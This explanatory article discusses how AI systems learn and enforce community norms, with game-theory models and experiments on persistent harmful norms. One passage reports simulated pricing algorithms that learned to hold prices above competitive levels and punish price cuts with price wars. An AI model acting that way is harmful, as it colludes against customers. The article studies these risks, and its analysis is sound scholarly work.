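# AI systems that learn and enforce community norms, and the risk of entrenching harmful ones

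## What social norms are and how AI systems come to enforce them

Social norms are the unwritten rules by which groups regulate their own members, such as how much to tip, when to interrupt and how soon to answer a message. People learn them mostly by watching what others do and what draws disapproval. Some AI systems now learn them in a similar way. A norm-learning system is an AI system that infers norms from behaviour, sanctions or text and acts on them, such as a chatbot that adopts the manners of a forum or a filter that removes the posts a forum's moderators would have removed.

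Many norms benefit their communities, but some are harmful, meaning that they leave the community, or some of the people they affect, worse off than an available alternative would. An AI system that learns a community's existing norms and then follows or enforces them may make the harmful ones harder to abandon. This effect is called entrenchment, an increase in the number of people, the time or the cost needed to abandon an existing norm. Whether it happens depends on what already holds the norm in place.

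### What makes a rule a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has given an exact answer, which much of the recent work on AI and norms cites. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, takes a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P consists of people who meet two conditions:

1. They know that R exists and that it applies in S.
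2. They prefer to follow R in S, provided they believe (a) that enough of P follows R in S, and (b) that enough of P expects them to follow it too.

An empirical expectation is a belief about what others do, and a normative expectation is a belief about what others think one ought to do. Some people comply when they hold both, because they regard what others expect of them as legitimate. Other people comply only if they also think somebody may punish them, and Bicchieri writes a separate version of (b) to cover them. A sanction is any penalty that people or systems impose for breaking a norm, from a disapproving look to a ban.

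The word "provided" matters most in the definition, because people who follow a social norm would stop wanting to if they learned that others had stopped, or no longer cared. As a result, a norm can exist even when hardly anybody visibly follows it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and leave them owing a favour. The norm of returning favours shaped much of what they did, but an observer would have seen few favours returned. Prohibitions are also hard to observe, because when one works, the prohibited behaviour doesn't occur.

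The definition excludes shared habits such as tooth-brushing. Everyone in a town may brush their teeth every morning, but each person would do so whatever the neighbours did, so the habit is not a norm. Asking for a salary in line with one's education does depend on what others do, since few people would try it where all their co-workers go by seniority.

Laws also differ from norms in how they are made and enforced. A state enacts a law on a known date and specifies whom it binds and what the penalty is. A social norm usually has no author, and people enforce it through gossip, ridicule or ostracism instead of fines. Norms can also conflict with laws. Bicchieri imagines a country where bribing officials is illegal and many people privately condemn it, yet bribery is common and tolerated. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, also offers a rough test for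 distinguishing social norms from moral ones, based on whether other people's violations excuse one's own. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but "my fellow soldiers did it too" is no excuse for killing prisoners.

Some researchers define social norms without referring to beliefs. Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), in *Human and nonhuman norms*, object that Bicchieri's account requires people to attribute beliefs to one another, an ability that most developmental psychologists think children lack before about four and a half. They start from behaviour instead, and define a norm as a pattern of conformity that a community maintains through social incentives, whatever its members think. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, also base their definition on sanctions, and call a behaviour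 normative when it is encouraged by a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval that holds among strangers.

This disagreement matters in practice for AI because conduct and sanctions leave records that a machine can train on, while the expectations in Bicchieri's definition mostly do not. A system could therefore reproduce a community's pattern of conduct perfectly and still contain no information about whether people would drop the rule if they could.

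### A rule that nobody likes

Suppose all ten members of a team answer work messages at eleven at night, though none of them enjoys it. Each would value a free evening at, say, 3 points. But anyone who stops alone looks uncommitted and loses 5 points by drawing remarks and being passed over for projects. While everybody answers, each scores 0. A member who stops alone scores 3 − 5 = −2, so nobody stops. If all ten stopped together, nobody would look lazy by comparison and each would score 3. That arrangement would also last, because a member who went back to answering alone would lose the free evening and gain nothing.

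Each of the two arrangements is an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that no one gains by abandoning while the others keep to it. Bicchieri stresses that an equilibrium need not be the best outcome available, and argues that every social norm, however it arose, creates two equilibria, one in which everyone follows the norm and one in which nobody does. Work is a natural setting for such norms because, in Bicchieri's account, reputation, blacklisting and gossip usually influence behaviour there more than the contracts that formally regulate employment.

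The points are invented, and only their order matters. If going quiet alone cost 2 and not 5, the first person to stop would come out 1 ahead, the next would too, and the rule would fall apart without any meeting or vote. So the size and certainty of the sanction decide whether a disliked rule survives. (The team may also suffer from pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a norm but believe that most others accept it.)

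The night-message rule is an *inefficient* norm because everyone would gain from changing it. Other harmful norms are *unjust* because some people gain from them at the expense of others. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) cites research on the dull but necessary jobs that every workplace has. Women volunteer for these jobs more often than men, are asked to do them more often, and say yes more often when asked. Everyone who avoids the jobs benefits. Bicchieri likewise says norms can help one group shut another out and keep resources for itself.

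Inefficient and unjust norms need different remedies. People may abandon an inefficient norm once a vote, a public pledge or an agreed end date convinces them that the others will stop too, since no one has a reason to resist. With an unjust norm, the same announcement mostly gives the beneficiaries warning. Change then takes bargaining power, a legal right or outside authority, and a survey may not even detect the problem. A private poll would show that all ten colleagues hate the late messages, but a poll about who takes the minutes would show that most of the department is content.

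Real cases often mix the two, and how we classify a norm can depend on whom we count. Bicchieri analyses honour killing, the murder of women by relatives to restore a family's standing, as a possible inferior equilibrium, because keeping the code harms families greatly and all would benefit from some other arrangement. The players in that analysis are the people who decide whether to obey the code. If we also count the women they kill, the norm is plainly unjust as well. Our assessment of the night messages also changes if we count a manager who gets several hours of free labour out of them.

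The observed norm is the one an observer would infer from a community's behaviour and sanctions. On this team, it is to answer at night. The endorsed norm is the one members would approve under a stated test, such as asking them privately, giving them time to reflect or holding a fair collective decision. Here, it is presumably to leave the phone alone until morning.

### Complying, punishing and selecting what people see

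AI systems affect norms in different ways. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) mentions systems that consistently reward certain behaviour, automated monitoring and moderation that discourage other behaviour, and recommendation systems that shape what information people encounter. It helps to ask which part of Bicchieri's definition each system affects.

Agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision, mostly comply with norms. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) note that agents have begun to browse public discussion boards for advice from other agents. These communities can exclude a newcomer who breaks an unwritten rule, often without saying which rule. That explains the interest in what these researchers call normative competence, the ability to work out from interaction alone what a community enforces.

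On the night-message team, such an agent might be an email assistant that has learned the team's reply times and sends its owner's answers at eleven at night. It reinforces colleagues' empirical expectations without punishing anyone, because they see one more prompt reply. The owner was the one person with a reason to complain, and may no longer have one because the assistant replies while they sleep.

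Moderation systems apply sanctions themselves. Leibo and colleagues describe how human moderators do this, with sanctions ranging from a polite request to stop to a permanent ban. They rely partly on written rules and partly on common sense and memory of how earlier disputes went. An automated moderator needs some substitute for that common sense and memory. In the office example, it would be software that scores response times and flags slow responders. Such software blurs the line between norm and law because it replaces a frown, which a colleague might have withheld, with a recorded penalty for everyone who is slow.

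Moderation can also go wrong by working against a community's practices instead of entrenching them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes minority users who reclaim a slur as an expression of identity. A moderator that rigidly bans the word would be enforcing a rule that conflicts with the community's own norm. Learning the observed norm better would fix that error, but it would not help the night-message team, where the observed norm is the problem.

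Recommender systems, which choose and rank what appears in a feed, decide which behaviour people see, even if they neither obey a norm nor punish anyone. *The Rules We Live By* traces empirical expectations to watching others conform over a long time, or to seeing what looks like the result of their conforming. Whatever selects these observations can therefore shift the expectation. If three people on a team post at midnight and seven do not, a workplace feed that puts the busiest threads on top will show the three, and a new employee could easily conclude that posting at midnight is normal there.

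These roles can overlap in a single product. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, argue that agents should recognise and follow norms and help enforce them, because agents that do neither could destabilise the social order they enter.

### Four claims to test

The worry about entrenchment is really several claims, and a person could accept some and reject others.

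1. **Harmful norms can be stable.** A norm can leave people worse off and still last, with no machine involved.
2. **Machines learn norms as they stand.** A system that learns from conduct and sanctions acquires the observed norm, whether or not anybody endorses it.
3. **Automated enforcement raises the cost of leaving.** Breaches that people used to overlook now carry a penalty, so that fewer people can afford to go first.
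4. **Feedback slows revision.** People adjust to the system while the system learns from people, and both stay close to where they began.

The stability of harmful norms has the longest literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of corruption, which can bring a society to the brink of collapse without leading to reform. Wynn and colleagues draw on theoretical work implying that group enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that populations keep their existing norms and that newcomers adopt them.

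On enforcement, *Agentic AI* (2025) argues that the speed and scale at which AI systems interact can make harmful norms harder to correct once established, and that opaque decisions are hard for users or regulators to contest. These effects are plausible but have not yet been measured.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) state the feedback claim more formally in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. They model a population in which every person has an assistant that learns the person's values and also influences them. They warn of "value lock-in", in which assistants tie people to values that no longer suit their circumstances. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), writing about language in *Technohybridism*, similarly argue that machine-written text re-enters the human practices that supplied the training data, and that this loop runs even if nobody retrains a model. By one estimate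 they cite, language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. They add that a frequent phrase does not become a norm until people and institutions take it up.

Stable harmful norms would exist without computers, so their existence alone is not evidence against AI. A machine could entrench such a norm through either enforcement or feedback. Its effect depends just as much on which norm it has learned. If the same enforcement software learned the norm that the night-message team endorses, it would flag people for writing after hours, which would help the team out of its bad equilibrium.

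Disapproval also helps sustain useful norms. Leibo and colleagues' examples include keeping promises, cleaning up after one's dog and returning a lost wallet. Hadfield and co-authors argue similarly that due process and equal treatment persist because ordinary people are prepared to penalize those who violate them. A safeguard that made every norm easier to abandon would therefore weaken useful norms as well as harmful ones.

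Their essay treats the problem as a balance between stability and adaptation, and gives legal institutions much of the credit for achieving it. For example, a legislature can introduce a seatbelt requirement, and people adjust after a while. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the work of Ryan Muldoon, reports that there is no simple way to change a social norm on purpose, as there is with a law.

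## Why harmful norms persist

A team of ten colleagues may keep answering messages at eleven at night even though they all hate the rule. If they have never discussed it, the cause may be pluralistic ignorance, in which each of them mistakes the others' prompt replies for approval, and one frank conversation might end it. If they have talked and know that they all hate the rule, they have a coordination problem, which can persist because each of them still loses by stopping alone.

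A new colleague would see ten people answering at night in both cases, but the difference matters when somebody tries to change the rule. An anonymous poll would help a team that suffers from pluralistic ignorance, but a team with a coordination problem already knows what the poll would show and needs a way for everyone to stop together.

### A small model of leaving a norm

A few lines of algebra make the coordination problem exact. The model is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real community. Suppose that leaving the norm is worth *g* to each person, and that the people who still keep it impose a total sanction of *h*(1 − *x*) on anyone who leaves, where *x* is the share who have already left. When nobody has left, the sanction is *h*. When half have left, it is half of *h*, since only half the community still disapproves. A person leaves once

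*g* > *h*(1 − *x*), which is the same as *x* > 1 − *g*/*h*.

The tipping point is the share of people who must abandon the norm before the rest gain by abandoning it too. It equals 1 − *g*/*h*, so with *g* = 2 and *h* = 3 it is one third.

| Share who have left | Sanction on a leaver | Net gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −1 |
| 1/6 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | +2 |

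Until one third of members have left, anyone who leaves is worse off and has reason to come back. Beyond that point, each departure lowers the sanction on the next person, and the norm collapses without further intervention. Everyone would be 2 points better off if they all left, yet the community can stay in the top row indefinitely.

The share of people who must move first depends only on the ratio of *g* to *h*. If *h* rises to 4, half the community has to abandon the norm before the rest will follow. There is no tipping point if *h* falls below 2, because the first person to abandon the norm already gains. On the night-message team, a free evening was worth 3 and the penalty for stopping alone was 5. The formula gives 40%, so four of the ten must stop before a fifth breaks even by joining them.

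People who leave a norm may also start to disapprove of those who still follow it. If they disapprove as strongly as the followers do, staying carries a penalty of *hx*, and people leave once *g* > *h*(1 − 2*x*). This halves the tipping point, to one sixth in the example.

Pluralistic ignorance enters the model through *h*, because people act on the sanction they expect rather than the one they would receive. Suppose only a few colleagues would mind, so the true *h* is 1, but everybody believes it is 3. The first person to leave would immediately gain a point, but nobody discovers this because nobody tries.

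### Paying to enforce a wasteful rule

The formula does not depend on what the norm requires, so a large enough *h* will hold a useful, harmful or arbitrary rule in place. Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed more generally, in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whether or not the group benefits.

Punishing people burdens the punisher, however. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out, punishment benefits the whole group, including members who comply but never punish. Punishers should therefore become scarce, and *h* should shrink. One thing that can counter this is a norm that obliges people to enforce another norm, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod called a metanorm. Some honour codes, for example, treat a student who fails to report a cheat as guilty too.

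*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether real people would pay to enforce a rule that only destroys value. In Melbourne, 232 students played in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 30 units of money and could put up to 20 of them into a common account. In the usual public goods game, the group as a whole profits from every contribution. In this version, each unit in the account paid 0.2 to each of the four players, or 0.8 in total, so contributing destroyed a fifth of the money. Contributing nothing was therefore best for both the group and each member.

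In half of the groups, players could also punish each other. After seeing the others' contributions, a player could spend 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. The software reshuffled the players' labels every round so that nobody could take revenge on a particular punisher.

Players contributed an average of 3.4 units a round in groups that could punish and 0.7 in groups that could not. In a parallel version, where contributions neither created nor destroyed value, the averages were 5.6 and 1.6. Across the two versions, 72% of the players who could punish did so at least once. In most cases, players who had contributed more than their partners punished those who had contributed less. Contributions started high in every condition but declined in groups without punishment.

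The damage was modest. Each player lost a fifth of an extra 2.7 units a round, which comes to 10.8 units over 20 rounds, out of the 600 each received. That total excludes what players spent on punishing one another and what they lost to penalties. Compliance was also far from full, at 3.4 out of a possible 20. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will enforce a wasteful rule, but a poor guide to how much waste they would tolerate elsewhere.

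Abbink and colleagues then ran a second experiment to test whether a norm lay behind the punishment. They showed 115 subjects the instructions of the wasteful game and asked them to rate how appropriate each possible contribution was. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate, and average ratings were favourable only for contributions above about five units. Some subjects also saw the record of a real game. Those who saw 19 rounds without punishment judged giving nothing less harshly than those who had read only the instructions. Among those who saw a game that allowed punishment, the softening was too small to be statistically reliable, and the more punishment they saw, the more strongly they condemned giving nothing (a rank correlation of 0.67 in absolute value, among 30 people). Punishment seems to have sustained the expectation that people should contribute, as well as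 the contributions themselves.

Subjects had probably carried a familiar rule about fairness or generosity into a game where it did harm. Abbink and colleagues compare this to exchanging Christmas presents, which is both generous and inefficient. They concede that unconditional moral conviction, rather than a social norm, could have produced the same behaviour. Subjects also earned money for picking the most common answer, not for giving their own opinion, so the ratings record normative expectations and could have been the same even if everyone privately thought that contributing was silly.

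### Whether it helps to know what others want

In *Everybody's doing it*, Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2016) tested what happens to a bad norm when people learn more about each other's interests. They think many bad norms began as good ones. Handshaking, on one account, started as a way to show that neither person was holding a weapon, and people still do it although it spreads infections.

Their experiment recreated that history in 50 rounds. At the University of Amsterdam, 322 people played in fixed groups of six or eleven, and in each round everyone chose door A or door B. Each door's value to a player was the sum of an amount common to the whole group and a random personal amount. Players saw only the total, so someone who found door B attractive could not tell whether the others did too. They also earned points for every group member who chose the same door and lost points for every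 member who chose the other. In the six-person groups with weak social pressure, the stake was 8 points per member, so a player who broke from an otherwise unanimous group went from gaining 40 points to losing 40. Strong pressure doubled the stake. Door A was worth much more at first, and groups settled on it, but after round 25 door B was worth more.

By the last round, 8 of the 15 groups under weak pressure had moved to door B, but none of the 15 under strong pressure had. The strong-pressure groups had many rounds in which every member's private value favoured door B, and in more than 80% of those rounds every member still chose door A. Under weak pressure, this happened in around 30% of such rounds.

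Smerdon and colleagues then changed what players in six-person, strong-pressure groups could find out. Eight groups got an anonymous bulletin board where players could post the door they intended to choose. The posts were not binding, and every player acted against a post at least once, but all eight groups still moved to door B. Four other groups had no board, but their players saw the common value and the personal amount separately, so they could work out roughly what door B was worth to everyone else. These groups also moved, slightly later. Their payoffs were the same as before, and anyone who switched alone would have lost just as much. In the version published in 2019, Smerdon and colleagues describe the evidence as clear support for pluralistic ignorance over the view that a bad norm lasts even when people know each other's preferences.

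That conclusion is somewhat uncertain, because a board on which people announce their intentions would also help with a coordination problem. The groups that saw the separate values provide a cleaner test, but there were only four of them.

In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) ruled out ignorance of others' preferences from the start. Their 1,020 participants formed 54 small societies, nearly all with 20 members. In each period, players were paired at random and each chose blue or green. Everyone initially earned more from blue, but players' preferences switched one by one, at random, until everyone earned more from green. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, and each player's penalty grew with the number of people choosing the other colour. Everyone knew how fast preferences were shifting,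 so nobody had reason to think the others would keep preferring blue.

The tipping point in this game is 0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*, where *b* is the benefit of choosing the preferred colour and *p* is the largest possible penalty. This is the version of the model above in which both sides disapprove of each other, with *b* for *g* and *p* for *h*. A few players will move before the tipping point because they expect their example to bring the change forward. Andreoni and colleagues calculated that enough players would do this to start a shift if the tipping point was below 35%, and that above this level the chance of a shift would soon drop to zero. They set up societies with tipping points of 23%, 30% and 43%, among other conditions, and the model's predictions were right in 96% of societies. A society could therefore keep choosing blue even after all its members had come to prefer green and knew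 that the others did too.

In one condition, the players chose the size of the penalty themselves. They set it too high, and the harmful norm persisted, though they could have escaped it by agreeing on a lower penalty.

These two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Someone who goes first needs to know that other people are about to choose green, not just that they would prefer it. Even in the coloured societies, Andreoni and colleagues found that policies that built a common understanding of the benefits of change were useful. Group size may also matter, since two people make up a third of a group of six, whereas reaching a 43% tipping point in a society of twenty takes nine.

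In Colombia, one norm persists even though people correctly judge what others think of it. "Don't be a toad" is a common rebuke there to anyone who reports or corrects another person's bad behaviour. In *Anti-Social Norms*, Fergusson, Guerra and Robinson (2024) had students divide money while a third student watched and could punish unfair divisions. When the divider could answer a punishment with the "toad" message, the threat of punishment no longer made the divisions fairer, even though the message affected nobody's payoff. Some 80% of players thought it inappropriate to invoke the rule, and they correctly guessed that most others agreed. Yet 55% of those on the receiving end initially expected the dividers to invoke it. A campaign telling Colombians that their neighbours dislike the rule would therefore tell them what they already know. The rule does not strictly meet Bicchieri's definition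 of a social norm, as Fergusson and colleagues acknowledge, because most people do not believe they ought to comply.

In many other cases, people do misjudge one another's views. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, cite a study of 125 countries in which 69% of respondents would give up some income to fight climate change, although people believed support was much lower, and a similar pattern for women's rights across 60 countries. Their mathematical model suggests that this can happen without anyone lying or keeping quiet, because private attitudes can change faster than people's beliefs about the attitudes of others. In the model, the gap between the two is sharp but short-lived in "loose" cultures, which tolerate deviation, and closes slowly in "tight" cultures, where dissent is risky. Gavrilets and colleagues conclude that accurate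 information works best in loose cultures, and that tight ones first need safer ways of speaking up, such as anonymity or legal protection.

### How many people it takes

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, paid groups of about twenty people to agree on a convention, then sent in confederates who pushed for a different one. They varied the confederates' share from group to group and found that once confederates made up about a quarter of a group, they consistently overturned the established convention. Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* contrasts this with the 51% that standard economic theory would require.

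It is easy to read too much into the well-known figure of 25%, because the participants had no stake in the old convention beyond matching their partners, and no one punished them for dropping it. The confederates held out because the experimenters had told them to, whereas a member of a real community who goes first personally suffers the consequences and may give up. In the Amsterdam experiment, groups that escaped the bad norm usually did so soon after about a third of their members had chosen door B at the same time. These results fit the algebra, in which the tipping point can lie almost anywhere depending on *g* and *h*, better than they fit any universal number.

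Who belongs to the minority also matters. Smerdon and colleagues defined a leader as a player who chose door B twice in a row while most of the group still chose A. None of the ten groups without a leader switched. This doesn't prove that leaders cause change, since people may be more willing to lead when change already looks likely. In the blue and green societies, the people who started the change tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more than the rest.

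### Enforcing a rule one privately rejects

*The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) argues that when nearly everybody dislikes a norm, some of the people who dislike it still punish those who break it. Someone who complies only to fit in may worry about seeming insincere, and criticising a rule-breaker is a good way to look sincere.

They tested the idea with a wine tasting. Fifty-two undergraduates, in groups of about six, sat at computers and tried three samples of non-alcoholic wine, labelled A, B and C. All three came from the same bottle, but the experimenters had added vinegar to C. Each student rated the wines after seeing the ratings of four others, which the computer had invented. These ratings put A at the top and B, the identical wine, at or near the bottom, on average below C. A fifth invented taster then gave A and B the same mark. Of the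 51 students with usable data, 27 had rated B below A.

Next, the students graded each other's ability as tasters. Among those who had gone along with the majority, students whose grades would be shown to the whole group graded the dissenter lower than they graded the others, while students who graded privately preferred the dissenter.

A second study, with 76 students, replaced the wine with a meaningless academic text attributed to an invented Harvard professor. Students rated it 1.56 out of 4 on average in private and 2.73 in front of the others. Again, the students who praised the text were harder on the dissenter in public than in private. In a third study, Willer and colleagues told 45 new students about a person who had praised the text and asked them to guess that person's private opinion of it. The guesses averaged 7.73 on a ten-point scale if the person had also marked down a critic,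 and 6.31 if not. Onlookers who see this pretence therefore believe that the norm has more support than it does, which gives those with doubts more reason to hide them.

False enforcement has limits. In a pilot where the invented tasters praised the vinegar wine itself, students trusted their own sense of taste and did not go along, so people may need to be a little unsure of their own judgement. The studies also left out the risks that criticising someone often carries in everyday life. In Kim and Zuckerman Sivan's (2017) online experiments about drinking on a college campus, reported in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, enforcers seemed sincere when somebody had asked for their opinion, but aroused suspicion when they spoke up unprompted in a setting where people already feared accusations of secret rule-breaking. Willer's students had all been told to grade one another, so false enforcement may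 work best where everyone is asked for a verdict, as in peer reviews at work.

A computer simulation suggests that insincere pressure can even be more powerful than sincere pressure. In *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences*, Helbing, Yu and colleagues (2014) found that simulated people established shared norms more effectively when they pressed others to copy their public behaviour than when they pressed for the behaviour they privately preferred. In another run, 80% of the population preferred one behaviour, but the other became the norm because nearly all of the minority practised their preferred behaviour from the beginning, while most of the majority did not practise theirs.

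### What a record of behaviour and sanctions leaves out

In the strong-pressure Amsterdam groups, the logs typically show six people choosing door A in both round 20 and round 45. Door A was the better choice in round 20 but the worse one in round 45, and nothing in the choices reflects that change. A norm-learning system trained on these logs would infer that members of the group choose door A, which would be a correct description of the observed norm.

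Adding records of sanctions to the data does not solve the problem. The Melbourne log would show high contributors paying to punish low contributors, as would a log of people enforcing a valuable norm. The wine-tasting data would be more misleading, since the system would learn from the public grades that the group disapproves of the dissenter, though many of the graders preferred the dissenter in private. More data of this kind would increase the system's confidence in the observed norm without improving its estimate of which norm people endorse.

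An AI system that infers attitudes from behaviour is likely to make its largest errors where behaviour is most consistent. Gavrilets and colleagues assume in their model that behaviour is a less reliable guide to attitudes in tight cultures, because people there have more to lose by showing what they think. Conduct is also most uniform in those cultures, so a machine would find their norms easiest to learn. Human observers face the same difficulty. According to Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, it is hard to know at any given moment whether a norm reflects what a society currently thinks or what it used to think.

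The experimenters could tell the difference because they had set the value of each door and had collected grades that no other participant would see. On the Amsterdam bulletin board, the anonymous posts switched from door A to door B at about the time door B became the better choice. In matching groups without a board, the choices never switched. A system that learns only from choices and penalties has no comparable information. If it also penalises people who leave the norm, it increases *h*.

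## How AI systems learn a community's norms

Researchers have designed systems that learn norms from records of who punishes whom, how people act, and what people write. Whether such a system filters out harmful norms depends on its objective, the quantity it is built to maximise or estimate accurately.

### Common behaviour and required behaviour

Every system that learns norms has to deal with the fact that common behaviour is not always required. Counting who does what would not distinguish a shared habit like tooth-brushing from a requirement like the night-message rule.

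Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, borrow an example from research on animals. If every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same water source, the landscape explains the pattern and there is no norm. Like Andrews and colleagues, they count a shared behaviour as a norm only if social incentives maintain it. One test is to remove the means of reward and punishment and see whether the behaviour disappears, allowing for internalised norms. Another is to restart the community several times under similar conditions and see whether it ever settles on a different behaviour. Trading firms that race to be fastest fail the restart test, because competition always pushes them towards the same physical limit.

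Pricing algorithms come closer to having a norm. In a simulation that Anagnou and Salge cite, such algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. The prices they settled on varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings. A norm like that would harm customers, and the algorithms learned it by trial and error, without human examples.

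Frequency is still useful evidence because, according to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the behaviours that adults approve of also tend to be more common. But a learner needs some further sign that people care whether others conform, and the three methods use different sources for that sign.

### Learning from penalties

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that learns a community's norms from the penalties its members impose. In one of their simulations, sixteen agents share a field of red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies, so the agents can all eat more if they agree on one colour and replant the other bushes in it. Half of the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, half get twice as much from green, and none prefer blue.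 Planting also takes time away from eating, so each agent would rather leave it to the others.

Agents can zap one another with a beam that freezes the target for a while, and a target zapped again soon afterwards loses 10 points. An agent's colour shows what it last planted, or turns grey if it has been eating instead, so the others can recognise shirkers and dissenters.

The method works as follows:

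1. **Data.** Whenever one agent could zap another, the system records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. A zap counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval. All agents receive all of these records.
2. **Inference.** Each agent trains a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to predict from the picture whether a group member would zap. If the classifier gives a zap a probability of *p*, its error is −log *p* when the zap happens and −log(1 − *p*) when it doesn't. A prediction of 0.9 therefore costs 0.11 if it is right and 2.3 if it is wrong.
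3. **Action.** An agent earns a bonus for zapping when its classifier puts the probability of a zap at 0.5 or more, and pays a fine for zapping when the probability is lower. It learns to punish what the group punishes, and the zaps it receives teach it to comply.

Filters trained on moderators' decisions use much the same recipe, with removed posts in place of zaps.

Groups of these agents coordinated better than groups without the classifier. On average, the leading colour filled more than half of the field, and the agents collected more reward overall. They didn't zap each other more often, so the gain came from changing whom they zapped.

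Some groups, however, settled on blue. If the agents happened to plant a lot of blue early on and zapped those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned that pattern and the bonus strengthened it. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They consider this an advantage for modelling real societies, which have many such norms.

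Neither the classifier's error nor the bonus distinguishes a useful norm from a harmful one, because the error measures how well an agent predicts zaps and the bonus rewards agreement with the group. An agent's ordinary reward does reflect the harm, since it depends on berries. But an agent that is the only one planting red in a blue field gets a slow-growing crop and probably a zap, so it is in the same position as a player who is the only one to leave door A.

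Vinitsky and colleagues also stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let training continue in a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell. One explanation they offer is that once everyone obeys a rule, there are no new examples of punishment to learn from, and the classifier forgets the rule. Freezing the classifier avoids this problem but could create another, because a frozen classifier cannot learn that the group has stopped disapproving of something.

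### Inferring rules from conduct

Agents can also learn rules without penalties, just by watching what others do. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built such agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. Their simulated world has apple trees, private territories and a river that needs cleaning. The learner starts with 68 candidate rules, such as "don't take apples from someone else's territory", and gives each a low probability. It assumes that the other agents also want apples, but may all be following the same rules as they pursue them.

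After each observed action, the learner updates every rule separately with Bayes' theorem:

*P*(rule | action) ∝ *P*(action | rule) × *P*(rule)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To find *P*(action | rule), the learner works out how valuable each action would be to someone who wanted apples and obeyed the rule, and assumes that people choose more valuable actions more often.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the learner gives the territory rule a probability of 5%, and then sees a hungry agent come across an apple on a neighbour's land. The agent would walk past the apple 20% of the time if there were no rule, and 95% of the time if there were one. Each time the learner sees an agent walk past, it multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75.

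| What the learner sees | Probability that the rule exists |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| One agent walks past | 20% |
| A second walks past | 54% |
| A third walks past | 85% |
| A fourth walks past | 96% |
| A fifth takes the apple | 63% |

In one version of the method, the learner obeys any rule whose probability reaches 95%, which here happens after the fourth sighting. From then on, when it plans its actions, it subtracts a penalty for breaking the rule. In another version, it randomly picks which rules to obey, in proportion to their probabilities.

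This method infers a rule from seeing agents give up something they want. If half of all agents would ignore the apple anyway, each sighting would multiply the odds by only 1.9, and the learner would need ten sightings instead of four. So the more people give up to follow a rule, the faster the method learns it. A colleague who gives up a free evening to answer messages is strong evidence for the night-message rule. Since useful rules also demand sacrifices, the learner can't use the size of the sacrifice to judge whether a rule is useful.

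In the main test, a learner spent 300 steps watching three experienced agents follow five rules. On average it found 83% of the rules, but only 32% of the rules it adopted were real, so it ended with roughly four real rules and nine false ones. A quarter of the way through, it had found only 25% of the rules, but 47% of those it had adopted were real. Longer observation therefore helped it find real rules but also led it to add false ones.

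Some false rules were what Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". Learners concluded, for example, that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, but the cleaners never let it get that dirty, so nobody had the chance to break the rule. Other false rules overlapped with true ones, because the learner judged each rule separately. Learners also tended to miss a real obligation to pay the cleaner, which was hard to fulfill because the farmer had to chase the cleaner around the map.

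Norms that agents learn in this way can outlast the agents who started them. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced agents one by one with newcomers who knew no rules, a prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Obligations, which newcomers had fewer chances to observe, tended to die out. In another experiment, agents who began without any norms converged on shared ones, many of which served no purpose. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suspect this happened because they had built in a penalty for breaking any rule an agent believed in, which helps to stabilise even harmful norms.

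The update rule contains no term for anyone's welfare. The five rules made the agents better off, but the experimenters had chosen them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan write that their agents "passively learn existing norms, then comply with them once learned", whereas people also judge when a norm is worth following and adapt it to new circumstances. They hope that later systems will help people deliberate about norms and improve them.

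### Completing a familiar pattern

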